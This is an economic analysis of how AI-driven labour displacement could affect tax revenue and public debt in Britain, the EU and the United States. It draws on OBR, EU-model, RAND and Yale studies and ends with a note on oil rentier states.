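The claim that labour's share is stable is weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series is at a record low of 52.7 per cent, though it uses a different definition and cannot be compared directly with ITIF's 57 per cent. An average over 73 years also doesn't show when the decline happened. In Autor and Kausik's data, the share fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1987 and 2019. This shows that labour's share can fall for decades while displaced workers keep finding new jobs. It is not evidence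 that AI reduces the share, because most of the decline came before modern AI.

ITIF's main argument, that people will adapt because they always have, is reasonable for AI that leaves them some tasks but not for AGI.

### Telling AI from an ordinary slowdown

If AI made wages stagnate by replacing workers, output and profits should keep growing while pay stood still. In a recession, by contrast, sales fall faster than firms cut staff, so profits usually fall first and labour's share often rises for a time.

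| | Ordinary slowdown | Stagnation caused by AI | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Usually slows | Keeps growing | Up 2.4% in a year |
| Profits | Usually fall | Rise | Up 23% in a year |
| Labour share | Often rises at first | Falls for years | Record low |
| Jobs | Lost in building and factories as well as offices | Lost mainly in exposed work | White-collar jobs down, others up |
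| Hiring once demand recovers | Returns | Stays low in exposed work | Unknown |

Most of the results in the last column look more like the effects of AI than of a slowdown. But an investment boom combined with high inflation could also explain the first three rows, and offshoring could explain the fourth. Growth per person has not clearly exceeded 2.5 per cent a year, which The Economist treats as a warning sign. Business output grew by 2.6 per cent over the past year, which is close to that threshold after subtracting population growth.

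Pay data would take years to settle the question, because real pay varies so much from one year to the next. Suppose it normally grows by 1 per cent a year, with random swings of about 1.5 percentage points around that average. A statistician who wants to be reasonably sure that growth has changed needs roughly

years of data = (2 × typical swing ÷ change in growth)²

If AI reduced real pay growth from 1 per cent a year to zero, it would take nine years for the averages to confirm the change. If real pay instead fell by 2 per cent a year, a change of three points, one year would be enough. A collapse in wages would therefore be obvious almost immediately, while a stagnation like the one in early nineteenth-century Britain could last most of a decade before the averages confirmed it. Even then, the averages would not show what caused it.

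Payroll records can give an earlier answer because they allow a comparison between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, whereas a recession or a rise in interest rates affects many occupations at once. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a difference in young workers' employment between exposed and unexposed occupations less than three years after ChatGPT's release. If AI is the cause, that difference should spread to older workers, widen as the models improve and eventually appear in pay.

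The next recession may provide the clearest test of AI's effect on jobs. The Economist points out that almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during downturns, when firms had to make radical changes to survive. A recession would at first make AI's effect harder to see, since hiring would fall everywhere. The useful evidence would be whether employers were hiring junior programmers and accountants again two or three years later, after output had recovered.

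## Britain and the European Union: tax revenue when wages shrink as a share of income

British government revenue has risen from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1900 to about 40 per cent now, one of the highest levels ever in peacetime, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Taxes on work have become its largest source. Parliament expanded income tax to pay for the First World War. Employers began deducting the tax from wages in 1944, and by 1945–46 it brought in 37 per cent of all revenue. National Insurance, which employers and employees pay on wages, became a major source after the war, and its share of revenue has more than doubled since. Government revenue is now far more exposed to a fall in wages than it was in the 1820s, when it came mainly from duties on goods and fell little as the weavers' pay collapsed.

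| Source | Per cent of GDP, 2025–26 | What the tax mainly falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 10.9 | Wages, but also pensions, rents and dividends |
| National Insurance | 6.8 | Wages |
| VAT | 6.7 | Household spending |
| Corporation tax | 3.3 | Company profits |
| Capital taxes | 1.7 | Capital gains, inheritances, sales of property and shares |
| Everything else | 11.0 | Fuel, local property and many smaller items |

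### Halving the wage share

In July 2026 the OBR published a scenario in which AI halves the share of GDP that goes to wages and salaries, from 40 per cent in 2030–31 to 20 per cent in 2075–76. The other 20 points go to profits. At the OBR's average effective tax rates, 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, the loss is

20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8 per cent of GDP

Tax revenue falls from about 38 per cent of GDP to under 35, a loss slightly larger than what corporation tax raises today. The OBR calls the scenario highly stylised and places it at the upper end of the range in the literature, though Korinek and Lockwood consider a larger fall in the labour share.

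The scenario assumes that the shift does not change total GDP, which is strange because firms adopt AI to produce more or spend less. Elsewhere, the OBR estimates that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade (the range is from under 0.1 to 0.8). For tax revenue in pounds to match the baseline by 2075–76, GDP would have to be about 11 per cent larger than the scenario assumes. That would take an extra 0.23 percentage points of growth a year, close to the OBR's central estimate, sustained for 45 years rather than ten.

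The OBR assumes that GDP grows by about 1½ per cent a year after inflation, so it nearly doubles over the 45 years. Real tax revenue still grows by about three-quarters, but because the share of GDP going to wages halves, the scenario implies that total real wages stay about the same for 45 years. That is slightly longer than wages stagnated during the industrial revolution, by most estimates.

Using a 46 per cent tax rate probably overstates the loss. That rate comes from dividing income tax and National Insurance, which together raise about 18½ per cent of GDP in the OBR's projection, by wages, which are 40 per cent of GDP. But some income tax comes from pensions, self-employment, rents and dividends, which need not shrink when wages do. If a fifth of income tax came from these sources, the rate on wages would be about 40 per cent and the loss about 2.7 per cent of GDP.

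The loss could also be larger than 3.8 per cent, depending on whose wages disappear. At current English rates, one salary of £90,000 yields about £40,000 in income tax and National Insurance, including the employer's part, while three salaries of £30,000 yield about £26,000 in total. Language models are best at office work, much of it well paid. According to City AM's *Britain’s most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*, finance and related professional services generated £110.2 billion of tax in 2024, or 12.3 per cent of all receipts. The OBR's calculation uses one average rate for all wages, so it would not include the extra revenue lost if bankers' and lawyers' wages fell more than carers'.

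### The larger problem is spending

Even without AI, the OBR expects public spending before debt interest to grow from 40 to 49 per cent of GDP between 2030–31 and 2075–76, mainly because of ageing, health costs and the state pension. That increase is more than twice the revenue loss in the AI scenario, which would add to the gap between spending and revenue.

AI might also reduce health spending. The OBR's baseline has it rising from 8 to 13 per cent of GDP, partly because productivity grows more slowly in hospitals than in the rest of the economy. If technology or tight budgets removed that extra cost pressure, health spending would reach only about 9 per cent. If AI were as useful in hospitals as in offices, the saving of 4 percentage points could therefore roughly offset the revenue lost through lower wages.

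If the government raises income tax thresholds only in line with prices while wages grow faster, people pay tax on a growing part of their income even though tax rates stay the same. Over the OBR's projection, this would bring in an extra 6 per cent of GDP, provided earnings grow 1.7 percentage points a year faster than prices. In the AI scenario, total real wages hardly grow, so the government would not get most of that extra revenue.

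The OBR finds that acting early costs much less than acting late, but there is little political incentive to do so. In the summer of 2026, the political scientist Ben Ansell wrote a discussion paper for the think tank IPPR on how to fund an ageing Britain. Ansell (2026) recalls in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* that newspapers and the shadow chancellor attacked the paper's proposal to tax the wealthiest working pensioners slightly more. The paper's much bigger proposals, on what to do if AI erodes the tax base, made no headlines.

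### The most a tax on work can raise

A government could try to keep its revenue by taxing the remaining wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood calculate how far this can go, using capital's share of output, α, which leaves labour with 1 − α, and ε, which measures how strongly people respond to tax. If ε is 0.5, people work about 5 per cent less when a tax cuts the share of pay they keep by 10 per cent.

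With a tax rate τ, workers keep 1 − τ of their pay, and the amount of work is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. In the model, a 1 per cent drop in work reduces output by only 1 − α per cent, because the machines are still there. Revenue is the tax rate times labour's share of output, which makes it proportional to

τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

The first factor grows with the tax rate and the second shrinks. Revenue peaks where one more step up in the rate gains as much as it loses:

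best rate = 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Multiplying this rate by labour's share gives the ceiling:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the results are:

| Capital share | Labour share | Rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 60% | 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
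| 95% | 5% | 98% | 5% |

The best tax rate on wages rises as labour contributes less to output, because the economy then loses little when people work less. But even at higher rates, revenue falls as wages shrink towards zero. The OBR expects income tax and National Insurance to raise 18.7 per cent of GDP in 2030–31. If labour's share fell to 20 per cent, even a 91 per cent tax on wages would raise slightly less than that.

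No government would want to be at the ceiling. In the first row, the 77 per cent tax cuts the amount of work by about half and output by about a third compared with no tax on work, so the 46 per cent is a share of a much smaller economy. The formula also assumes a fixed stock of machines, but investors might build fewer if there were fewer people to work with them.

The ceiling limits revenue as a share of output, so the amount of money raised can still grow if output grows enough. Between the first row and the third, maximum revenue falls from 46 to 18 per cent of output, so output has to grow about 2.5-fold to keep the amount constant. That takes 63 years at 1½ per cent a year and 19 years at 5 per cent. If output grew tenfold, the government could raise nearly four times as much from wages as before. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labour earnings could rise or fall in absolute terms.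 Either way, they expect governments to look for other revenue, such as taxes on household spending, because the gap between workers and owners of capital would widen.

### When household spending shrinks too

The OBR's scenario covers only taxes on income. *Government size and automation* (Casas and Torres, 2022; journal version 2024) also includes the tax on consumption, and finds a much larger loss of revenue. In its model, firms can produce with people and ordinary equipment, or with autonomous machines that need no people. The autonomous machines spread until people do almost no paid work, while tax rates stay at the average for rich countries.

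| Revenue as a share of output | No autonomous machines | Almost no human work |
|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 15% | 2% |
| Consumption tax | 15% | 5% |
| Tax on labour income | 10% | 1% |
| Tax on capital income | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Total | 42% | 11% |

The tax on capital income hardly grows even when capital earns nearly everything, because most of those earnings go towards replacing worn-out machines. An autonomous machine loses 20 per cent of its value each year, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary equipment. In the model, savers need a return of about 3.4 per cent before tax, so a machine worth £100 has to produce £23.40 a year, of which £20 pays for its replacement. The 24 per cent tax applies only to the remaining £3.40 and raises about 80 pence, or 3.5 per cent of what the machine produces. Consumption tax falls short for the same reason, since most of what the economy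 makes is replacement machines rather than things households buy.

The fall in revenue from 42 to 11 per cent of GDP overstates the loss, because GDP counts machines that replace worn-out ones as output, although they make nobody richer. The consumption-tax figures imply that households consume about 82 per cent of output at the start and about 27 per cent at the end. Revenue therefore falls from about half of consumption to about two-fifths. That is a fall of about a fifth, compared with about three-quarters when revenue is measured against GDP. The result depends heavily on how quickly the machines wear out.

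Casas and Torres calculate that keeping revenue at 42 per cent of output by raising only the tax on capital income would require increasing its rate from 24 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Raising each tax enough to maintain its own revenue works even worse. By the time autonomous machines have a weight of 38 per cent in production, the income tax on wages is 59 per cent and social security contributions are 90 per cent, and soon afterwards people stop working.

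Earlier waves of automation had smaller effects on tax revenue. *Automation and taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2024) compared the spread of industrial robots and computers with tax revenue in 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016. Before 2008, revenue was lower where robots spread faster, mainly because taxes on capital brought in less. Over the whole period, the paper found no significant effect of robots and only a weak negative effect of computers. It concludes that new jobs made up for the early losses, and that worries about public budgets are short-sighted if they are based on a technology's first years.

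The early losses may have been larger than the paper reports. It says that an increase in robot density of one standard deviation, a typical difference in the data, went with a 0.07 per cent fall in revenue. But the regression uses the logarithm of revenue, so the coefficient of −0.069 means a fall of nearly 7 per cent. As a share of GDP, revenue fell by about one percentage point, but this fall was not statistically significant. The later recovery is still good evidence that tax systems can cope with machines that take over only some tasks.

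### The European Union: a larger economy and a larger deficit

Even a modest step in automation could widen deficits, as Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, found for the 27 countries of the EU. Their model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers health, education, social work, defence and administration. Everyone stays in work, and firms can rent as many machines as they like at a fixed price. The starting figures are for 2023:

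| | EU-27 |
|---|---|
| Average tax rate on labour income | 37.0% |
| Average tax rate on capital income | 19.6% |
| Labour's share of income in the market sector | 46.1% |
| Labour's share of income in public services | 77.6% |
| Public services as a share of the economy | 18.3% |

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Each newly automated task at first costs 20 per cent less. Output grows by 12 per cent, wages by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent. If tax rates stay the same, the deficit before interest payments rises by 0.87 per cent of value added, which is GDP before taxes like VAT.

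Nearly all of this comes from the gap between the two tax rates. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points:

0.817 × 5 + 0.183 × 2.5 = 4.5

The tax gap is 17.4 points, and 4.5 × 0.174 is about 0.79. The remaining 0.09 comes from Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When factories and offices automate, wages rise everywhere, including in schools. A factory can pay the higher wages out of what it saves, but a school that still needs one teacher per class becomes more expensive to run. In the benchmark, the cost of the same public services rises by 1.5 per cent relative to market goods.

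These figures assume that governments provide as much health care and education as people would choose to buy if they paid the full cost, which is 11 per cent more than before. If governments instead keep services at their previous level, the deficit falls by 1.54 per cent of value added and private consumption grows by 17 per cent. If services grow by 7.3 per cent, the deficit stays the same. AI's effect on the budget in this model therefore depends mainly on how much of the extra income people want to spend on public services.

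Bastani and colleagues do not predict which case governments will choose. The demand-led case seems closer to what has happened, at least in health. As Americans have grown richer, they have spent a rising share of their income on health care, and the OBR expects British health spending to grow faster than the economy even without an ageing population. If people want health care to grow faster than their incomes, the deficit rises by more than 0.87 per cent.

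In the demand-led case, automating public services as well as the market sector makes the deficit slightly worse. If machines take over 5 per cent of tasks in both, the deficit rises by 0.92 per cent, compared with 0.83 per cent if public services do not automate. Services become cheaper, but all the additional income goes to capital, which is taxed at a lower rate than labour, and a richer public wants more services. In the model, tools that help teachers and doctors do their own work better reduce the deficit, because they make services cheaper without taking income from labour.

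Governments could more than offset the rise in the deficit by tying pensions and other cash benefits to wages or prices, but pensioners would fall behind the rest of the economy. These benefits amount to 17.6 per cent of value added in the EU, and the main calculation assumes that they grow as fast as the economy. In the benchmark, tying them to wages would reduce spending by 1.5 per cent of value added, and tying them to prices would reduce it by 2.0 per cent. Britain's "triple lock" instead raises the state pension each year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest, so the pension would keep rising even if wages stood still. The OBR projects state pension spending of 9 per cent of GDP by 2075–76 with the lock and 7 per cent if pensions only followed earnings.

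The estimate is too low if AI leaves many people without work, because it assumes full employment. It also assumes that firms can get more machines. If they could not, at least for some years, the deficit would rise by only 0.47 per cent, but wages would fall by 9 to 10 per cent as displaced workers competed for the remaining tasks.

### Slovakia and the Netherlands

The same amount of automation raises the deficit by 1.43 per cent of value added in Slovakia and by 0.41 per cent in Luxembourg. The difference comes mostly from how much more heavily each country taxes labour income than capital income. The gap is 29 percentage points in Slovakia and about 7 in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A country that taxes the two at similar rates loses little revenue when labour income becomes capital income. The size of the public sector explains much less of the difference.

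Some countries' ranks depend on how the income of self-employed people is classified. The calculation treats all of it as capital income, although a Greek taxi driver's earnings, for example, are mostly pay for driving. When Bastani and colleagues count two-thirds of such income as labour income, Greece drops from second place to twenty-third. In every check they make, the deficit rises in all 27 countries if services follow demand and falls if services stay fixed.

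The British gap of 19 points is close to the EU average of 17.4. The OBR's loss is larger mainly because its wage share falls by 20 points of GDP, more than four times the fall in the EU benchmark.

### Income that leaves the country

The calculations so far assume that the machines' owners are residents who pay tax and spend their money at home. That is unlikely for most European countries, because the leading AI companies are American and Chinese.

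Suppose an employer in an EU country replaces a clerk who costs €40,000 a year with an AI service that costs €30,000. The table below is based on the EU's average tax rates and on the assumptions that the whole €30,000 is profit for the AI company and that people spend all their after-tax income in their own country.

| Who does the work | Tax the country collects |
|---|---|
| The clerk | €18,900 |
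| An AI service from a domestic company | €13,100 |
| An AI service from a foreign company | €3,300 |

The country loses about 30 per cent of the revenue if the AI company is domestic and more than 80 per cent if it is foreign. In the foreign case, it collects only the tax on the €10,000 the employer saves and on what the owner buys with it. VAT on the service raises little, because a business can normally claim it back. If the clerk finds another job at the same pay, the clerk keeps paying tax and the country has more revenue than before.

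Foreign ownership makes a large difference even in Bastani and colleagues' benchmark, where displaced workers find other work. If foreign investors finance all the additional machines, they receive about a fifth of all capital income. When only their home countries tax that income, the deficit rises by 2.9 per cent of value added, even if the government keeps public services fixed. When the country that uses the machines can tax it, the deficit rises by 0.8 per cent if services follow demand and 0.2 per cent if they stay fixed. The right to tax foreign owners is therefore worth more than 2 per cent of value added, over twice the 0.8 per cent rise.

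Countries often can't use that right in practice. A government can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a lasting presence there, such as an office or a factory, and a company can sell AI over the internet without one. A company that does have a local subsidiary can shift profits to a country with lower taxes. If a German subsidiary takes €100 million from customers and pays €90 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for the right to use the AI model, Germany can tax at most €10 million. Tax law requires such payments to match what unrelated companies would charge each other, but nobody knows the market price of a model that its owner never licenses to outsiders.

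Some countries gain when multinational companies shift profits to them. In Ireland, these profits inflate measured output so much that they distort Bastani and colleagues' results, making the public sector look small and the economy unusually dependent on capital. A country can tax only the users of AI if the companies that make it are based elsewhere and book their profits elsewhere.

Having a leading laboratory is not enough to protect a country's tax revenue either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its researchers pay British income tax, but its profits belong to the American company Alphabet. But many Europeans own American shares through their pension funds, and their governments tax some of that income when the pensions are paid out. Bastani and colleagues assume that residents earn nothing from assets abroad, so their estimate of 2.9 per cent is too high for a country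 with large foreign investments, such as the Netherlands. It is more realistic for countries whose households own few shares.

The OBR mentions another cost for countries without a large AI industry. If investors move their money to wherever the data centres are, interest rates could rise in Britain, and the government would pay more to borrow while collecting less tax.

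## The United States federal budget under AI scenarios

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States can tax profits that largely escape European governments. But two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about how AI would affect the federal budget. Price and Suresh, of the research organisation RAND, conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable to AI that displaces workers. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) find that AI would leave federal debt lower relative to GDP in all four of their scenarios, including one in which millions of people permanently lose their jobs.

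### How much revenue depends on pay

Individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in 84 per cent of federal revenue in 2024, according to Price and Suresh. In a RAND brief from November 2026, Wenger puts the share that comes from taxes on labour at about two-thirds. The likely reason for the difference is that people also pay income tax on dividends, interest, capital gains, pensions and business profits. Payroll taxes, which fund Social Security pensions and Medicare (public health insurance for older people), raised about 35 per cent of revenue and fall almost entirely on pay. Income tax raised about 49 per cent. If two-thirds of it came from pay, labour's total contribution was

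35 + ⅔ × 49 = 68 per cent

Two-thirds is the better measure of what automation threatens, because the 84 per cent includes taxes on investment income, which AI could increase.

Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. If 12 per cent of hours disappeared and nothing replaced the lost income, federal revenue would fall by about 8 per cent if those hours had yielded the average amount of tax, and by 16 per cent if they had yielded twice that. For comparison, revenue fell by about 17 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis, partly because Congress had cut taxes. Losses so far are much smaller, at less than 1 per cent of revenue even if each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would have brought in $25,000 a year in tax.

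### Why cheap AI could be worse for the treasury

Price and Suresh vary two things: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. The four combinations are easiest to see with one worker. At 2026 rates, a single lawyer on $250,000 a year yields about $82,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's part. Suppose an AI system that costs almost nothing to run takes over the lawyer's work. A monopolist could charge the full $250,000 for it and would owe 21 per cent corporation tax on the profit. The government would then collect each year:

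| | AI at a monopoly price | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer finds a similar job | $134,500 | $82,000 |
| The lawyer finds no job | $52,500 | $0 |

In the top row, tax revenue falls while the lawyer is looking for work, as it does in a recession, but eventually recovers in full. In the bottom row, tax on monopoly profits replaces about two-thirds of the lost revenue. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. That fits the rates for the highest earners, who pay about 41 per cent of each additional dollar in income and Medicare taxes.

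If AI is sold at cost, the lawyer's clients save $250,000, but the United States has no VAT or federal sales tax, so the federal government collects little when they spend the money unless it becomes somebody else's taxable wages or profits. Cheap AI could also destroy profits that the government already taxes. A tax-preparation company would lose its income as well as its staff if customers switched to an almost free AI service. Price and Suresh think AI could undercut many firms in this way.

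If prices fell across the economy, incomes in dollars could fall even though people were producing as much as before, but the government's debts would not shrink. Federal debt is now 101 per cent of GDP, and a 10 per cent fall in prices with unchanged output would push it to 112 per cent. Social Security also doesn't cut pensions when prices fall. But the government would pay less for some of its purchases.

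This danger depends heavily on the Federal Reserve, which aims for 2 per cent inflation. If it met that target, legal advice could become much cheaper while other prices rose, and total income in dollars would keep growing. Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal policy to keep total spending stable, but cautiously, since more government spending would add to the debt. Even if that worked, the government would collect less from a competitive AI industry than from a monopoly with large profits.

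### Four scenarios in which debt is lower

Dynan and colleagues start from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the official forecaster for Congress. Federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent thirty years later. The CBO already assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The scenarios add more:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Debt after 30 years, compared with baseline |
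|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | 16% | The top fifth, from work and capital | None | 49% lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 16% | The top fifth, from work and capital | 2% | 49% lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 35% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 6% | 49% lower |

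Debt rises in all four scenarios, though less than it would without AI, reaching 136 per cent of GDP in the first and 126 per cent in the others.

Greater inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households. In the last scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points. People who keep their jobs get none of the extra income. If labour's share of income started at 60 per cent, it would fall to about 42 per cent.

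The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but the same effect on debt, because the government taxes capital more lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax rate on the new capital income in steps. New investments that earn only enough to attract investors face a rate of about 10 per cent. Existing assets and unusually high profits face corporation tax at 21 per cent and then an effective capital gains tax of about 9 per cent on what is left:

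1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28 per cent

They assume that half of the income is of each type, which gives a rate of 19 per cent, and reduce that to 15 per cent to allow for evasion. If the gains instead went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, at the 25.9 per cent rate, debt would end at about 81 per cent of GDP, which is 94 percentage points below the baseline and also below today's level.

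The two tax rates in this calculation are another reason cheap AI could hurt revenue. The 28 per cent rate applies to monopoly profits. But an AI company in a competitive market would earn only the ordinary return on its data centres, and the government would tax much of that at about 10 per cent.

### Would voters accept the spending path?

Higher revenue explains little of the improvement. In the first scenario, Dynan and colleagues attribute the 39-point difference in debt to three causes:

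| Cause | Effect on debt after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Spending before interest grows more slowly than GDP | 30 points lower |
| Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP | 2 points lower |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, after allowing for higher interest rates | 7 points lower |

Spending grows slowly in part because the law ties existing retirees' pensions to prices. A pension worth 40 per cent of the average wage at age 67 would be worth about 30 per cent at 87 if real wages grew by 1.5 per cent a year, and 27 per cent if they grew by 2 per cent. Higher incomes also mean that fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

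Other savings depend on how forecasters treat programmes that Congress funds each year, such as defence, research and transport. In the first scenario, this spending falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056. The CBO's method would put it at 4.0 per cent, which Dynan and colleagues consider unrealistic.

History suggests that voters would not accept all of this. Defence spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and other annually funded spending has shown none for six decades. Federal revenue has also stayed roughly level as a share of GDP for six decades, so Congress might give back the extra revenue. Although real median income has risen by more than half in fifty years, Americans have not become more supportive of higher taxes or lower benefits.

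The pension savings may last longer than the others, because retirees have lived with price-linked pensions for decades and Congress would have to pass a law to make pensions more generous. Cuts to research or the armed forces, by contrast, require repeated decisions by Congress, and the agencies would need more money to match rising private-sector pay. Pensioners could still demand a larger increase if they saw the rest of the country becoming rich without them.

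If spending kept pace with GDP, the improvement in the first scenario would shrink from 39 points to about 9, and debt would reach 166 per cent of GDP. The growth boost in the last scenario is twice as large, so slow spending growth probably contributes nearly 60 points, more than the whole 49-point improvement. By that rough calculation, debt would end up higher than without AI if voters insisted that spending keep up. The finding that debt falls even when capital takes all the gains therefore depends on the government shrinking relative to the economy.

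### Why the two studies can both be right

RAND's study is mainly about revenue, while Dynan and colleagues measure debt relative to GDP. These can improve or worsen separately. Suppose federal revenue would have been 18 per cent of GDP without AI. In the last scenario, GDP is 35 per cent larger and the government collects 15 per cent of the extra income:

(18 + 0.15 × 35) ÷ 1.35 = 17.2 per cent of GDP

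Revenue falls as a share of GDP, consistent with RAND's argument about lightly taxed capital, but the government collects 29 per cent more money. Debt falls relative to the baseline because spending grows more slowly than revenue.

The studies also make different assumptions about who loses their job. RAND expects many displaced workers to be highly paid. Dynan and colleagues leave out the tax lost when displaced workers' pay becomes capital income, arguing that it might be small if most of them earned low wages. Suppose instead that the 6 per cent of workers who lose their jobs had earned twice the average, and that the government had taxed their pay at 30 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent it collects from capital income. By the thirtieth year, the government would be losing revenue worth about 0.8 per cent of GDP a year. If displacement built up steadily, the loss would add about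 12 points to the debt before interest and reduce the 49-point improvement to about 37.

The speed of the change matters more. The extra growth in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios accumulates over thirty years, whereas Price and Suresh consider AI displacing either a tenth of the workforce during a transition or all of it. The budget looks much worse if wages fall without a rise in output, as in the OBR's scenario for Britain. Price and Suresh also argue that households without wages would buy less, so businesses unrelated to AI would also lose income. Dynan and colleagues assume there is enough demand for everything the economy produces. They acknowledge that demand might fall short because rich households save more of their income, but they don't model that case.

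All of these scenarios except full displacement are mild compared with what some economists now consider possible. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Annual GDP growth reaches 15 per cent, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share falls almost as far in four years as it does in thirty in the harshest scenario above. Two years of such growth would add 32 per cent to GDP, so revenue in dollars could rise sharply, but Congress would have very little time to arrange support for people who had lost their pay.

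### The cost of helping displaced workers

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, modelled productivity growth of 2.5 per cent a year over the next five years, up from 1.8 per cent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports these results:

| Scenario | Federal debt in 2035 |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118% of GDP |
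| Productivity surge with full employment | 100.3% |
| Productivity surge, fewer people in the labour force, $5,500 a year in support for each displaced worker | about 108% |
| The same, with support of about $42,000 a year | 112% |

The surge lowers debt by nearly 18 points, but displacement adds back about 8 points if support is low and 12 if it is generous. In *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, Angelo (2026) warns that AI can therefore reverse the rise in debt only if the government abandons displaced workers. But the figures suggest that most of the added debt comes from having fewer people at work. An extra $36,500 or so in support per person adds only 4 points, so the first $5,500 probably adds about 0.6. That leaves about 7 of the 8 points, which the government would not recover by refusing to help displaced workers.

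Support for displaced workers could cost far more if job losses were larger. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and cash to workers displaced by foreign trade, received $633.6 million in 2021 and served 107,454 people, or about $5,900 each, according to Columbia Gorge News. Its authorisation lapsed in 2022. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, AI would leave about 10 million people without work. Paying each of them $42,000 a year would cost around $420 billion, or 1.3 per cent of today's GDP. A basic income of $15,000 for everyone would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

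Other estimates also find that AI would reduce the deficit but not eliminate it. Reason (2026) calculates that an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would raise $834 billion in 2036, about a fifth of that year's projected deficit. A working paper from the think tank Brookings finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP, but that other effects of an AI boom could cancel out more than half of this reduction. The effects it considers include higher interest rates, lower revenue from taxes on labour, more years of pensions as people live longer, and higher defence spending because of an AI arms race.

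In a second Yale estimate, rapid AI growth combined with a falling labour share raises revenue by $216 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times that amount.

### High earners and the stock market

The top tenth of taxpayers received about half of all reported income in 2022 and paid about 72 per cent of federal income tax. Payroll taxes are less concentrated, because the Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026. Even so, federal revenue depends heavily on a few million lawyers, managers, doctors, programmers and investors, and would fall sharply if AI replaced them. If AI instead made them more productive and better paid, revenue would rise, as it does in Dynan and colleagues' second scenario. AI could do both at different times, for instance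 by helping senior lawyers before it can do their work.

A stock-market boom could hide the damage for several years. When technology employees receive shares as part of their pay, the government taxes the shares as wages, at their price on the day the employees fully own them. If the price has doubled since the company promised the shares, the taxable pay has doubled too. Investors also owe capital gains tax when they sell shares at a profit. Tax receipts could therefore grow while firms hired fewer people, and official figures would count some of the increase as tax on labour.

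Much of the wealth created by a boom is never taxed. Investors who keep their shares owe no tax on the gain, and when they die, their heirs can usually sell without paying tax on the increase in value during the owner's lifetime. At Dynan and colleagues' effective rate of 9 per cent, a $1 trillion rise in the value of shares would eventually bring in about $90 billion of capital gains tax. Heavy investment also delays corporation tax, because companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. A company that spends $100 million on chips can reduce that year's tax bill by $21 million if it has enough profit to deduct the cost from.

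Tax receipts that depend on share prices can fall quickly. Federal capital gains tax receipts fell from about $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, after the dot-com crash. In January 2001, the Congressional Budget Office had projected budget surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the following ten years. By 2002 the government was in deficit, after the crash, a recession, tax cuts and new spending.

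## Oil states: governments that live on resource income

Some governments already live on income that hardly depends on their citizens' work. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue but employed at most 3 per cent of the workforce, according to *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987). If most citizens there had stopped earning wages, their governments would have lost very little revenue. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether such governments also respond less to what their citizens want.

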